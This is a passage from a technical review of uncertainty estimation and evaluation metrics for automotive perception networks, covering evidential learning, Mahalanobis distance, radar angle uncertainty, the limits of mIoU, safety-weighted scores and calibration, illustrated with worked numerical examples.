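The usual remedy is to penalize moving away from the uniform distribution, which represents a complete lack of evidence. The engineer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. Bengs and colleagues calculated the best output under squared error for repeated tosses of a fair coin. The table gives, in bits, the remaining uncertainty about the coin's bias, from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for complete ignorance.

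| Weight λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

With the three larger weights, the uncertainty falls as the data grows, as it should. But its size depends as much on the weight λ as on the data. The uncertainty is the same for 1,000 tosses with λ = 0.1 as for 100,000 tosses with λ = 10.

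Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in those proofs but reached a similarly critical conclusion with a different argument. For a widely used group of losses, they derived the exact target output of training: αᵢ = 1 + *p*ᵢ/λ, where *p*ᵢ is the true share of class *i* and λ is a weight in the loss. For the return from a car or a bridge, with true shares of 0.7 and 0.3, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 changes α from (8, 4) to (71, 31) and lowers the uncertainty from 0.17 to 0.02. The formula does not include the number of training examples, and in their experiments the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

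The formula applies to inputs like those in the training data. For other inputs, a network that outputs its evidence directly can produce any value, because no training example constrains the output. Some versions add unfamiliar examples to the training set and train the network to output no evidence for them. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage from this on small photographs, and the results depended on the type of network.

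The evidence is still useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which evidential networks often do well. Shen and colleagues consider the networks better suited to this than to measuring uncertainty. Detection even improved as they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raises the target for familiar inputs to 10,000 units of evidence. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the estimates as relative rather than absolute. A ranking is enough for some purposes. For example, the outdoor mapping method in *E2-BKI* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) discards a set percentage of the most uncertain map elements.

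An emergency-braking function needs a fixed uncertainty threshold, however, and the scale of the evidence can change with the type of network. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks that label camera images with 19 classes. DeepLabV3+'s raw scores reached about 1,500, while SegFormer's typically reached only 5. If each network uses positive scores directly as evidence and only one class has a positive score, these maximums give uncertainties of 0.01 and 0.79. A threshold of 0.5 would accept DeepLabV3+'s most confident pixels and reject SegFormer's.

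### Attempts to repair evidential networks

One fault is that training cannot correct the scores of cells without any evidence. Many evidential networks set negative scores to zero, so a small change in such a score has no effect on the output. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that these are the examples the network most needs to learn from. About 12% of SegFormer's pixels had only negative scores, which made them look completely unfamiliar even though the network had a valid prediction for them. Brosch and colleagues fixed this with the softplus function, ln(1 + exp(score)), which is always positive.

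*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which predicts clicks on search results, accepts the theoretical criticism and treats evidential learning as a heuristic. To reduce the problem, it adds a term that keeps the output spread over several possibilities and stops training before the distribution collapses to a point. This may work well in practice, but the uncertainty depends partly on when the engineer stops training.

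As a more fundamental fix, Shen and colleagues train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their outputs. This adds computation during training, but the vehicle still needs only one pass. On small photographs, the method was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar inputs and errors, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. But the single network learns the spread only for the training inputs, so its output for an unfamiliar object is still an extrapolation.

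Brosch and colleagues instead change the loss. They argue that squared error pushes the network towards overconfident predictions, so they replace most of it with a Wasserstein loss, which measures how much probability would have to move to the correct class. In its simplest form, this is 1 minus the predicted probability of the correct class.

On its own, this loss also favours overconfidence. For the return that comes from a car 30% of the time, an occupied share of *q* gives an average loss of 0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.7*q*, or 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This is lowest at *q* = 0, so the network would learn to call every such cell free. Brosch and colleagues keep a squared-error term, typically with a weight of 0.45, but in this example the combined loss is still lowest at about *q* = 0.08.

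Brosch and colleagues' tests on camera images had mixed results. They measured how well the uncertainty ranked unfamiliar pixels above familiar ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On RoadAnomaly21, a set of varied and unusual scenes, their DeepLabV3+ network scored 57.9, while the best of seven other methods scored 42.8. On RoadObstacle21, which shows objects on the road, their network scored 7.1, while the entropy of an ordinary softmax network scored 28.4. They nevertheless conclude that the gains were particularly clear on RoadObstacle21.

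The new loss also made the labels less accurate. The mIoU of DeepLabV3+ on ordinary street scenes fell from 80.1% to between 51.1% and 62.7% with the version of the loss used in that comparison. SegFormer's mIoU fell by only about 3.4 percentage points.

Work on the problem continues, for example in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), which takes a Bayesian approach.

### Distance from the training data

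Distance methods leave the trained network as it is. The software first runs the training data through the network and records the features of each cell, usually just before the last layer. For each class, it calculates the mean *μ* of the features and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. On the road, it computes the Mahalanobis distance between a new cell's features *z* and each class:

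*d* = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*))

If even the nearest class is too far away, the software flags the cell as unfamiliar. The covariance matters because some features normally vary more than others. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

Density methods instead estimate how common each combination of features is in the training data. Shen and colleagues describe a version that uses these densities to calculate evidence. The evidence for each class is the number of training cells in that class multiplied by the class's density at *z*, and α is the evidence plus 1. If the training data has 10,000 free cells, a density of 0.01 gives 100 units of evidence, and 0.000001 gives 0.01. In principle this answers the main criticism of evidential networks, because the evidence disappears far from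 the training data.

In practice, density is hard to estimate when there are many features. Suppose a class has 64 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical training cell then lies at a distance of about 8 from the mean, where the density is about 10¹⁴ times lower than at the mean. An unfamiliar object whose features lie near the mean would get more evidence than almost any real example. Shen and colleagues found that density-based versions can perform poorly even in a moderate number of dimensions.

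Both types of method also fail if the network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one, which is the collapse described earlier for Bayesian heads. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) finds that center loss, which pulls the features of each class together during training, makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. A Mahalanobis distance computed at several scales did best in that study.

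The false alarm rate also depends on the scene. Brosch and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis method on camera images, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels. It wrongly flagged 8.7% of the familiar pixels on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, which shows lost objects on the road, and 87.0% on RoadAnomaly21. The scenes in RoadAnomaly21 differ from the training images as a whole, which may make even ordinary pixels look unfamiliar. Even a rate of 8.7% would mean 870 false alarms in a grid with 10,000 familiar cells.

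No distance measure can flag debris that returns no echo, because the network receives the same input as for empty road. Distance also does not reveal ambiguity. If returns from bridges and stopped cars are both common in the training data, their features are close to the mean even though the label is uncertain. A system that uses distance therefore needs a second measure, such as the entropy of the softmax shares, for ambiguous cells.

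### Uncertainty about position and angle

A network can also predict the noise in a return's position, which separate probabilities for each cell cannot express. *RaUF* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) trains a network to convert dense radar data into points, each with a standard deviation for its distance, horizontal angle and vertical angle.

In one dimension, their loss is (error/σ)² + ln σ², where σ is the predicted standard deviation. With an error of 1 m, the loss is 2.6 for σ = 0.5 m, 1 for σ = 1 m and 2.3 for σ = 3 m. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so the network learns to predict how large its errors usually are.

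The formula Σ = *JDJ*ᵀ converts the uncertainty in distance and angle into a region on the map. *D* contains the variances of distance and angle, and *J* describes how a small change in each moves the point. For a return 50 m straight ahead with standard deviations of 10 cm and 1 degree, the region is an ellipse with a standard deviation of 0.1 m along the line of sight and 0.87 m across it. The ellipse covers several 20 cm cells, one of which probably contains the object.

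The network also uses speed to suppress ghost returns. If the car drives at 20 m/s, a stationary object 30 degrees to the side approaches the radar at 17.3 m/s, and one at 60 degrees approaches at 10 m/s. A return at 60 degrees with a speed of 17.3 m/s may therefore be a ghost. But a moving road user can also cause this mismatch, so it does not prove that the return is false.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets and their own recordings, using lidar points as the reference. On data from the higher-resolution of ColoRadar's two radars, learning the uncertainty reduced the average distance between radar and lidar points by 37%. Most of this reduction came from one of the six scenes, and across the other five it was 9%. The uncertainty also helped to estimate the vehicle's movement between scans. The errors were 22% lower than those of GICP, a standard method that estimates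 uncertainty from the arrangement of neighbouring points.

Many false points remained. In two test sequences from RaDelft, the other public dataset, 41% and 50% of the points were more than half a metre from any lidar point. Wang and colleagues call their uncertainty estimates well calibrated but report no calibration score, so it is unclear how often the true position lies inside the predicted ellipse.

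Kulkarni and Reddy (2026), in *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, focus on the angle. Their network takes a small block of radar data, about 6 m deep, and determines whether it contains zero, one or two vehicles. For each vehicle, it outputs a direction *μ* and a concentration κ, which define a von Mises distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian for angles. The probability density at angle φ is proportional to exp(κ cos(φ − *μ*)). When κ = 0, every direction is equally likely. For large κ, the standard deviation is about 1/√κ radians, or 5.7 degrees for κ = 100.

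The study used simulated data from a 77 GHz radar with 16 virtual antennas and compared the method with an evidential network that had the same feature layers. The von Mises results for angles combine three networks, while the evidential results come from one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distribution.

| | Von Mises, three networks | Evidential, one network |
|---|---|---|
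| Angle within 5 degrees, one vehicle | 87% | 68% |
| Angle within 5 degrees, two vehicles | 80% | 74% |
| Detecting disturbed data (AUROC) | 0.941 to 0.959 | 0.974 to 0.991 |

A single von Mises network also counted vehicles slightly more accurately, at 92.0% to 93.1% compared with 91.0%. Tracking software can use its output distribution directly to calculate how likely a return is to belong to a known vehicle.

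The reported widths need checking before anyone relies on them. In one example, Kulkarni and Reddy give a concentration of 38.8 and a standard deviation of 4.6 degrees, but that concentration corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.3 degrees. Several other examples have the same factor-of-two discrepancy.

The last row of the table is also less useful than it looks. Kulkarni and Reddy created the disturbed data by adding noise and replacing some of the antenna channels, then ranked the examples by a score that combines the predicted uncertainty with the actual error in the angle. A vehicle on the road could not compute this score, because the true angle would be unavailable.

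## Why can a high mIoU hide a dangerous error?

Researchers usually rank segmentation networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU), a single number for a whole test set. A network can miss a row of posts in the vehicle's own lane and lose less than a thousandth of its score.

### A worked example

To calculate IoU for one class, evaluation software compares each cell's predicted label with its true one. Cells of the class that have the right label are true positives (TP). Cells that wrongly carry the label are false positives (FP), and cells of the class that carry some other label are false negatives (FN). The formula is

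IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and mIoU is the average over the classes, each with equal weight.

For example, a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each 20 cm wide, covers 40 m by 40 m. Of its cells, 24,000 are actually free, 6,000 occupied, 1,000 moving and 9,000 unknown. A network labels all of them correctly except 12 occupied cells containing a row of posts across the lane. It labels these free, much as the Aptiv network did with the bollards.

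| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 24,000 | 12 | 0 | 0.9995 |
| Occupied | 5,988 | 0 | 12 | 0.9980 |
| Moving | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.0000 |
| Unknown | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.0000 |

The mIoU is 0.9994 out of a possible 1. Suppose a second network finds the posts but draws the walls slightly too thick, marking 300 free cells as occupied, and has an mIoU of 0.985. Anyone choosing by mIoU would pick the first network, even though a car relying on it would drive into the posts.

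The mIoU score also doesn't measure confidence. Suppose two networks produce exactly the labels in the table, but the first gives the post cells a share of 0.99 for free and the second gives them 0.55, with the rest going to occupied. Their mIoU is identical. A planner that receives the shares would get a 1% chance of an obstacle from the first network and a 45% chance from the second, and only the second would be a reason to slow down.

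### What the average leaves out

The posts barely affect the score because they share a class with walls and parked cars. If they had their own class, its IoU would be 0 and the mIoU over five classes would be 0.80, even though no label in the grid had changed.

Radar studies often merge classes, partly because their data is sparse. RadarScenes distinguishes ten kinds of moving object, but almost all studies use fewer than half of them, according to *Redefining Radar Segmentation* (2025). Most also put static objects and false returns together in one class, "static", so mistaking a post for clutter doesn't lower the mIoU. *SemRaFiner* (2025) is typical, with six classes including "static".

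Rare classes count for even less in the weighted mIoU that Ninfa and colleagues and Goenawan and colleagues report. Goenawan and colleagues use it to keep extremely rare classes from dominating the average. In their K-Radar test set, drivable area and vegetation carry 70% of the weight, and all road users together carry less than 5%. If RadarGSOcc's IoU for pedestrians rose from its current 0% to 100%, its ordinary mIoU would rise by 7.1 points, but its weighted mIoU would rise by only 0.06 points.

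Objects that do not occur in the test data cannot lower the mIoU. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026), in *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, tested lidar networks on four public datasets. One of them, Vaihingen, defines nine classes, but the test area contains only four, so they averaged the IoU over those four. This is sensible because counting each missing class as zero would make the score depend on which area they held out. But the result is no evidence about the other five classes, and the results table has no row for objects outside the class list, such as a fallen load.

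Cells without a label are excluded from the calculation too, as in the General Motors study. *Easy3D-Labels* (2025), which is about camera networks, reports mIoU only on the dataset that supplies a mask of the voxels its cameras can see. The choice of which cells to exclude can affect the score more than the choice of network. When Goenawan and colleagues raised the confidence required of a label from 0.2 to 0.8, the number of labelled voxels fell by 45% and RadarGSOcc's mIoU rose from 4.0% to 7.6%. They warn that these scores are not directly comparable, because changing the threshold changes the test.

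Researchers may also restrict the area they score. In *Probabilistic Semantic Mapping for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications*, Paz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a top-down map from camera images and lidar. They used data only up to 15 m ahead of the vehicle because the accuracy of the image labels dropped sharply beyond that. This limit was reasonable for their aim of making maps, but a car at 50 km/h covers 15 m in just over a second, so the score would be of little use for assessing braking.

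Every cell in the scored area has the same weight, and most cells are far from the car. In a map that reaches 40 m in each direction, the central 15 by 15 m square makes up 3.5% of the area. *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Zou et al., 2026) reports errors in that square separately for 12 camera networks that predict a risk value for each cell. Two of the networks had almost the same mIoU, 25.5% and 25.1%, but the one with the higher mIoU had a 36% larger average error near the car. The network with the highest mIoU overall did not have the smallest error near the car either, although the difference was small.

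Evaluation software normally adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all test frames before it calculates IoU. If the posts appear in one of 1,000 otherwise perfect grids, the pooled mIoU is 0.9999994. Pooling can also hide poor performance in a particular weather condition. In *IDD-AW*, Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023) tested a camera network on Indian traffic scenes in bad weather and low light. Its IoU for pedestrians was 76% over all test images but 48% in rain.

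The last problem arises when engineers split the data into training and test sets. Consecutive frames of a recording are nearly identical, because a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 m between frames at ten frames per second. If an engineer assigns 80% of the frames to training at random, 96% of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set, and a network that memorises scenes scores well. The usual precaution is to keep all the frames from a drive in the same set. *Radar Velocity Transformer* (2025) does this with RadarScenes, using 130 sequences for training, 6 for validation and 22 for testing. Shaik and colleagues also split their images by drive.

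Training and test data from separate drives may still cover the same streets. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair therefore split the data by area, in one case training in Lille and testing in Paris. With these splits, accuracy ranged from 29% to 95%, depending on the dataset and the network. This kind of test is harder and closer to what happens when a car enters a town where nobody has collected data. However, a strict split can leave very little data for testing. For example, *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* (2025) trained a radar network on five scenes and held out one.

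### Failed classes behind good averages

Results from real sensors show the same effect as the worked grid. *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (Bhandary, Hochgeschwender and colleagues, 2020) compares a single lidar network against dropout and against ensembles of up to 20 networks, using 4,071 scans from SemanticKITTI, a German driving dataset with 19 classes. The table gives IoU for some of the classes, with a dropout probability of 0.1.

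| | Single network | Dropout | 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 92.3% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| Car | 84.5% | 84.5% | 82.0% |
| Bicyclist | 50.8% | 49.1% | 54.9% |
| Person | 33.7% | 37.8% | 42.7% |
| Bicycle | 15.6% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| Other vehicle | 27.5% | 25.8% | 18.6% |
| Truck | 17.0% | 19.1% | 12.8% |
| Motorcyclist | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| mIoU, all 19 classes | 44.9% | 47.0% | 48.4% |
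| Overall accuracy | 86.9% | 87.9% | 88.7% |

Accuracy is 88.7%, but the IoU for motorcyclists is zero in every configuration tested, whatever the dropout rate or ensemble size. The ensemble raised mIoU by 3.5 points but lowered the IoU for cars, trucks and other vehicles. Someone who read only the bottom two rows of the table would conclude that the ensemble was better in every respect.

The uncertainty estimates gave some indication of the failure. Bhandary and colleagues found that entropy was low for classes with a high IoU, such as road and car, and higher for motorcyclists.

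Newer networks have this weakness too. In the 2026 tests by Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair, the network RandLA-Net had an accuracy of 94.3% in Paris but an IoU of zero for pedestrians, who accounted for more than 137,000 of the test points. PointNet++ had almost the same accuracy, 94.7%, but an IoU of 45% for pedestrians. In radar, RadarGSOcc has an IoU of 38.2% for occupied voxels of any class but 0.0% for pedestrians, motorcycles, bicycles and traffic cones. *UnsOcc* (2026) lists results for four earlier camera networks in open-pit mines, all with 0.00% for pedestrians.

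### What mIoU is good for

Despite these faults, mIoU is a better summary than accuracy, which can be high even when a network gives every cell the most common label. Shaik and colleagues call mIoU an excellent general-purpose metric and object only to using it as a measure of safety.

mIoU can also show changes that accuracy hides. On Toronto-3D, a lidar dataset of city streets, Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair gave a small network an uncertainty estimate as an extra input. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.3%, while mIoU rose from 34.6% to 37.5%. The network had begun to recognise poles, whose IoU went from 0% to 28%, and overhead lines. This is a gain for a vehicle that must avoid posts. But the higher mIoU hid a drop in the IoU for cars from 62% to 41%.

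Weighting all classes equally keeps rare classes from being neglected, but it can also make the score erratic when a class has very few points. Another dataset, AHN3, has 17.2 million test points, of which 23 are water and 38 belong to a reserved class for bridges and similar structures. PointNet++ got both classes wrong, so its mIoU is 36%, although its average IoU over the other three classes is 60%.

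According to *Automatic Labelling & Semantic Segmentation with 4D Radar Tensors* (2025), IoU is unsuitable for radar because radar points are noisier than lidar points and include echoes from hidden objects. If the radar correctly detects a van behind a truck and the lidar does not, the detection counts as a false positive. Instead of IoU, the study reports detection probability and false alarm rate for each class, though it puts pedestrians and bicycles in one class.

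These two numbers should be read together. In the RaDelft reproduction, small changes to the class weights in the loss considerably shifted the balance between them. Even a low false alarm rate can mean many false alarms, because over 99% of the RaDelft voxels are empty. If 99% of a million voxels are empty, a 1% false alarm rate produces about 9,900 false alarms, roughly as many as there are occupied voxels.

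### Scores by class and by object

The simplest remedy is to publish the IoU of every class, as most of the studies above do. This reveals the missing motorcyclists, but not the missing posts, which are part of a class that scores 0.998. A separate mean for rare classes helps only partly. *UnsOcc* leaves out drivable surface and terrain, which lowers the score of the best of the four earlier methods from 15.7% to 9.0%, but that mean still hides the zero for pedestrians.

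A worst-class score would reveal the error that mIoU hides, but all four methods would score zero, so it could not rank them. On AHN3, the score would also depend on just 23 points of water. A worst-class score is therefore unreliable when the smallest class has few examples.

Counting objects instead of cells gives small objects the same weight as large surfaces. Suppose the worked grid contains 50 objects, one of which is the row of posts, and an object counts as found if the network marks at least half its cells. If the network misses only the posts, object-level recall (the share of objects found) is 98%. This 2-point loss is about 30 times the loss in mIoU. Recall still does not show whether the missed object was in the lane or behind a fence. It should also be reported with a false alarm rate, because a network that marks every cell as occupied has a recall of 100%.

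*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes an object's location into account. It treats an object as critical if it is closer than the safety distance in RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), a set of formulas for how much room a vehicle needs. In a simplified version for a stationary obstacle, a car at 50 km/h that reacts after 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 30 m. On a slippery road, where the car brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 46 m, so a post 40 m away is critical only on the slippery road. The method relies on a list of the true objects, so it cannot classify an object as critical if the annotators or the lidar missed it.

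A different approach looks for errors that lie close together. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, judge each camera image as safe or unsafe in three steps:

1. They discard errors outside a critical region, which in their test is the bottom centre of the image.
2. They discard errors along the edges of objects if the network chose the class on the other side of the edge, on the assumption that the planner keeps a sufficient margin.
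3. They slide a square window over the image and report "unsafe" if errors fill at least half of it. They start with a window as large as the image and shrink it step by step to a width of 20 pixels. The small window alone is not enough, because errors can be sparse in every small window and still dense in a large one.

Of the two example images, the one with 86% of its pixels correct was judged "unsafe", while the one with 84% correct was judged "safe". This shows that the position of errors matters more than their number, although two images are too few to tell how reliable the verdicts are.

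Step 2 would also delete all 12 errors from the missing posts if each post is one cell wide, because every cell would then lie on an edge and the network's label for it, free, is the class on the other side. Step 3 has trouble with thin objects too. Cheng and colleagues estimate that a pixel covers about 0.9 cm at 50 m, so a post 8 cm wide fills only 43% of the smallest window. They suggest tall, narrow windows for objects such as pedestrians.

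### Scores weighted by danger

Other metrics keep the IoU formula and make dangerous errors more expensive. Safe mIoU, which Shaik and colleagues introduced with their dataset, uses a tree of labels in which related classes share a branch. Truck and bus are 1 step apart, and sidewalk and motorcycle 3. For each class on a list of important ones, the score is

IoU − Σ (*d*/*n*) × (pixels of the class with wrong label *s*) / (TP + FP + FN)

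where the sum runs over all wrong labels, *d* is the distance between the two classes and *n* is the number of levels in the tree, here 4. Calling a truck a bus thus costs little and calling it road costs more.

Their network's mIoU was 64% and its Safe mIoU was 51%. For pedestrians in rain, the score fell from 48% to 15%, and for bicycles it was negative. Shaik et al. (2024), in *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic*, later asked entrants to optimise Safe mIoU and evaluated submissions on both scores.

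The result depends on the list of important classes and the shape of the tree, both of which someone has to choose. The distance between two classes is the same in both directions, although mistaking a motorcycle for a sidewalk is more dangerous than the reverse. The position of an error does not affect the penalty. An error in a few cells also still has little effect on the score. In the worked grid, even the largest possible distance lowers it only from 0.9994 to 0.9989.

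Metrics based on distance or time take position into account. *SkyShield* (2026), a study of drones, triples the weight of an error if the drone would reach that spot immediately. The extra weight shrinks as the time to collision increases and disappears at 5 seconds. Correct predictions get no extra weight, so easy cells nearby cannot make up for mistakes. If the weight applies to the false positives and false negatives in the formula, tripling the weight of the 12 post cells lowers the mean for the occupied and moving classes from 0.999 to 0.997. *SkyShield* also excludes unknown voxels, so an obstacle in a hidden area has no effect on the score.

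*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a related measure for object detection that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the vehicle. A predicted box that cuts off the near end of a parked car therefore scores worse than one that cuts off the far end. This helps to compare detections that are roughly right, but not objects that the network misses completely, because they have no overlap to weight.

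Scoring only a fixed area near the car, as Chen and colleagues do, prevents distant cells from diluting the score. However, a 15 by 15 m square centred on the car extends only 7.5 m ahead, which the car covers in about half a second at 50 km/h. Knowing about the posts is most useful well before that. A better region would follow the planned path and grow with speed, but then the same error could affect the score on one route and not on another.

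RayIoU, which several camera studies use, compares distances along rays instead of individual voxels. A ray counts as correct if the predicted class matches and the predicted distance is close enough to the true one. According to *SuperQuadricOcc* (2025), this addresses a weakness of mIoU, which networks can raise by predicting too many voxels. RayIoU also gives near objects more weight, since a post 5 m away blocks an angle ten times as wide as the same post at 50 m. However, if a post stands 1 m in front of a wall, both belong to the class "occupied" and the tolerance is 2 m, a network that misses the post and predicts only the wall is still scored as correct on those rays.

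### Scores based on the planner

The most direct way to judge an error is by whether it would change how the car drives. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores detected objects by their influence on a planner. Missing a car behind a barrier may not change the planned path, while missing the posts would. People without special training who compared detection results for the same scene agreed with this metric significantly more often than with the standard ones.

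The drawback is that the score now depends on both the perception system and the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that the same perception output can get a different score with a different planner, so scores are comparable only when the planner is the same, and engineers must verify that planner first. If the planner reacts poorly to posts, a failure to detect them would look harmless. The score also depends on the traffic situation. If the car is about to stop at a red light in front of the posts, the error has no effect in that recording, but it could cause a crash when the light is green.

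Such a metric can distinguish the two networks with identical labels only if the planner responds differently to their outputs. If the planner receives only the labels, it drives into the posts with either network, and both get the same poor score. If it receives the probability each network assigns to an obstacle and brakes above 10%, it drives on at 1% and stops at 45%, so the scores differ. With a 50% threshold, it drives on in both cases and the scores are equal again.

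## How is an uncertainty estimate tested?

A planner that brakes when an obstacle is more than 10% likely needs that percentage to be right, and mIoU does not measure this. Some tests compare the network's probabilities with how often it is right. Others measure only whether wrong or unfamiliar cells are ranked as more uncertain than the rest. An estimate can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. With two classes, for example, halving all the network's raw outputs (logits) changes the probabilities but leaves the cells in the same order of uncertainty.

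### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A network is calibrated if 80% of the cells it labels with a confidence of 0.8 have the right label, and likewise for every other confidence. To check this, engineers sort the test cells into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and the points of a calibrated network lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number:

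ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of cells in bin *b* and *n* is the total. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the image and document classifiers of the time typically had an ECE of 4% to 10%. They suggest that large networks become overconfident because training keeps raising their confidence after they already classify nearly all the training examples correctly.

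Easy cells dominate a grid's ECE because they far outnumber the others. Suppose 39,000 of the 40,000 cells in the grid with the missing posts have a confidence of 0.99, and 99% of them are right. The other 1,000 lie around obstacles and have a confidence of 0.9, but only 60% are right. The ECE is 0.025 × 0.3, or 0.75%, although 400 cells near obstacles are wrong. One of the camera networks that Yu and colleagues tested on top-down grids had an ECE of 0.4% and an IoU for vehicles of only 28%. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, would be 30 percentage points in the example, but it can be large by chance if a bin contains few cells.

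Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 10,000 cells have a confidence of 0.9. The network labels 9,000 of them "free" and is right for 95%, and it labels the other 1,000 "moving" and is right for 45%. Overall, 90% of the labels are right and the gap is zero, although the network is badly overconfident about moving objects. The same can happen if 9,000 of the cells come from dry weather and 1,000 from rain.

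Class-wise ECE compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies separately for each class, then averages over the classes. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*, describe it as a common measure. For a rare class, however, most cells correctly have a probability near zero, which again makes the average error look small. One proposed remedy is to leave out probabilities below a small threshold. The result also depends on the number of bins, because wide bins let over- and underconfidence cancel, and narrow ones contain too few cells for a reliable frequency.

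A well-calibrated estimate is not necessarily useful. In the grid with the posts, 60% of the cells are free, so a network that gives every cell a free share of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but does not show where the free cells are. Very wide error ranges can also be calibrated, so *RadProPoser* (2025), which estimates human poses from radar, reports the average predicted variance alongside the calibration error.

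A radar network's output also needs correcting if rare classes had extra weight in training. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) gives occupied cells 64 times the weight of unoccupied ones, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true occupancy frequency of 1 in 65. Dividing the odds by 64 should correct for the weighting, but engineers still need to check the result on test data.

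### Log loss and Brier score

Log loss is the cross-entropy from training, −ln(*p*), averaged over the test cells. The Brier score is the average of Σ(*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)², where *p*ᵢ is the share of class *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. They are proper scoring rules, which means a network gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities. For example, if 30% of the cells with a certain pattern of returns are occupied, an occupied share of 0.3 gives an average Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for a share of 0.

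These scores also penalise predictions that are calibrated but do not distinguish between cells. The network that gives every cell a free share of 0.6 has an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.48, whereas a network that is always right and certain has a Brier score of 0. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses both scores to check that its findings do not depend on using ECE.

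Unlike mIoU, log loss distinguishes the two networks that miss the posts. At each post cell, the network with a free share of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, and the one with 0.55 has a loss of 0.8. But only 12 cells are affected, so the averages over the grid differ by only 0.001. The loss should therefore also be reported for obstacle cells alone. Log loss and the Brier score both combine accuracy and calibration, so a better score does not show which has improved. Log loss is also infinite if the correct class has a share of exactly 0 in even one cell, while the Brier score cannot exceed 2.

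### Removing the most uncertain cells

A risk–coverage curve shows whether the cells with high uncertainty tend to be the wrong ones. The software removes cells in order, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the error rate among the remaining cells (the risk) against the share that remains (the coverage). Suppose 400 of 40,000 cells are wrong and 300 of those errors are among the most uncertain tenth. Removing that tenth lowers the risk from 1% to 0.28%. The precision curves for the Aptiv network are a version of this test. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes an earlier version, which plots a vision system's accuracy against the share of inputs for which it gives an answer.

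The curve depends only on the order of the cells, so a good curve does not mean that the probabilities are right. Like the Aptiv curves, it can also hide confident errors. If the 12 post cells are the only errors and are among the most confident half of the grid, removing the other half raises the risk from 0.03% to 0.06%, which still looks excellent on a plot. A car also cannot remove cells the way the software does, because it has to drive through some of them. A curve for the cells along the planned path would be more informative than one for the whole grid.

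### Detecting errors and unfamiliar objects

Three other measures treat uncertainty as an alarm that should go off for wrong cells or, in a separate test, for unfamiliar objects:

- AUROC, used earlier for photographs, is here the chance of ranking a random cell of the kind sought above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5.
- FPR95 is the share of ordinary cells that also set off the alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the cells sought.
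- AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of alarms that are right and recall is the share of the sought cells that the alarm catches. Chance gives the share of sought cells in the test data, which may be tiny.

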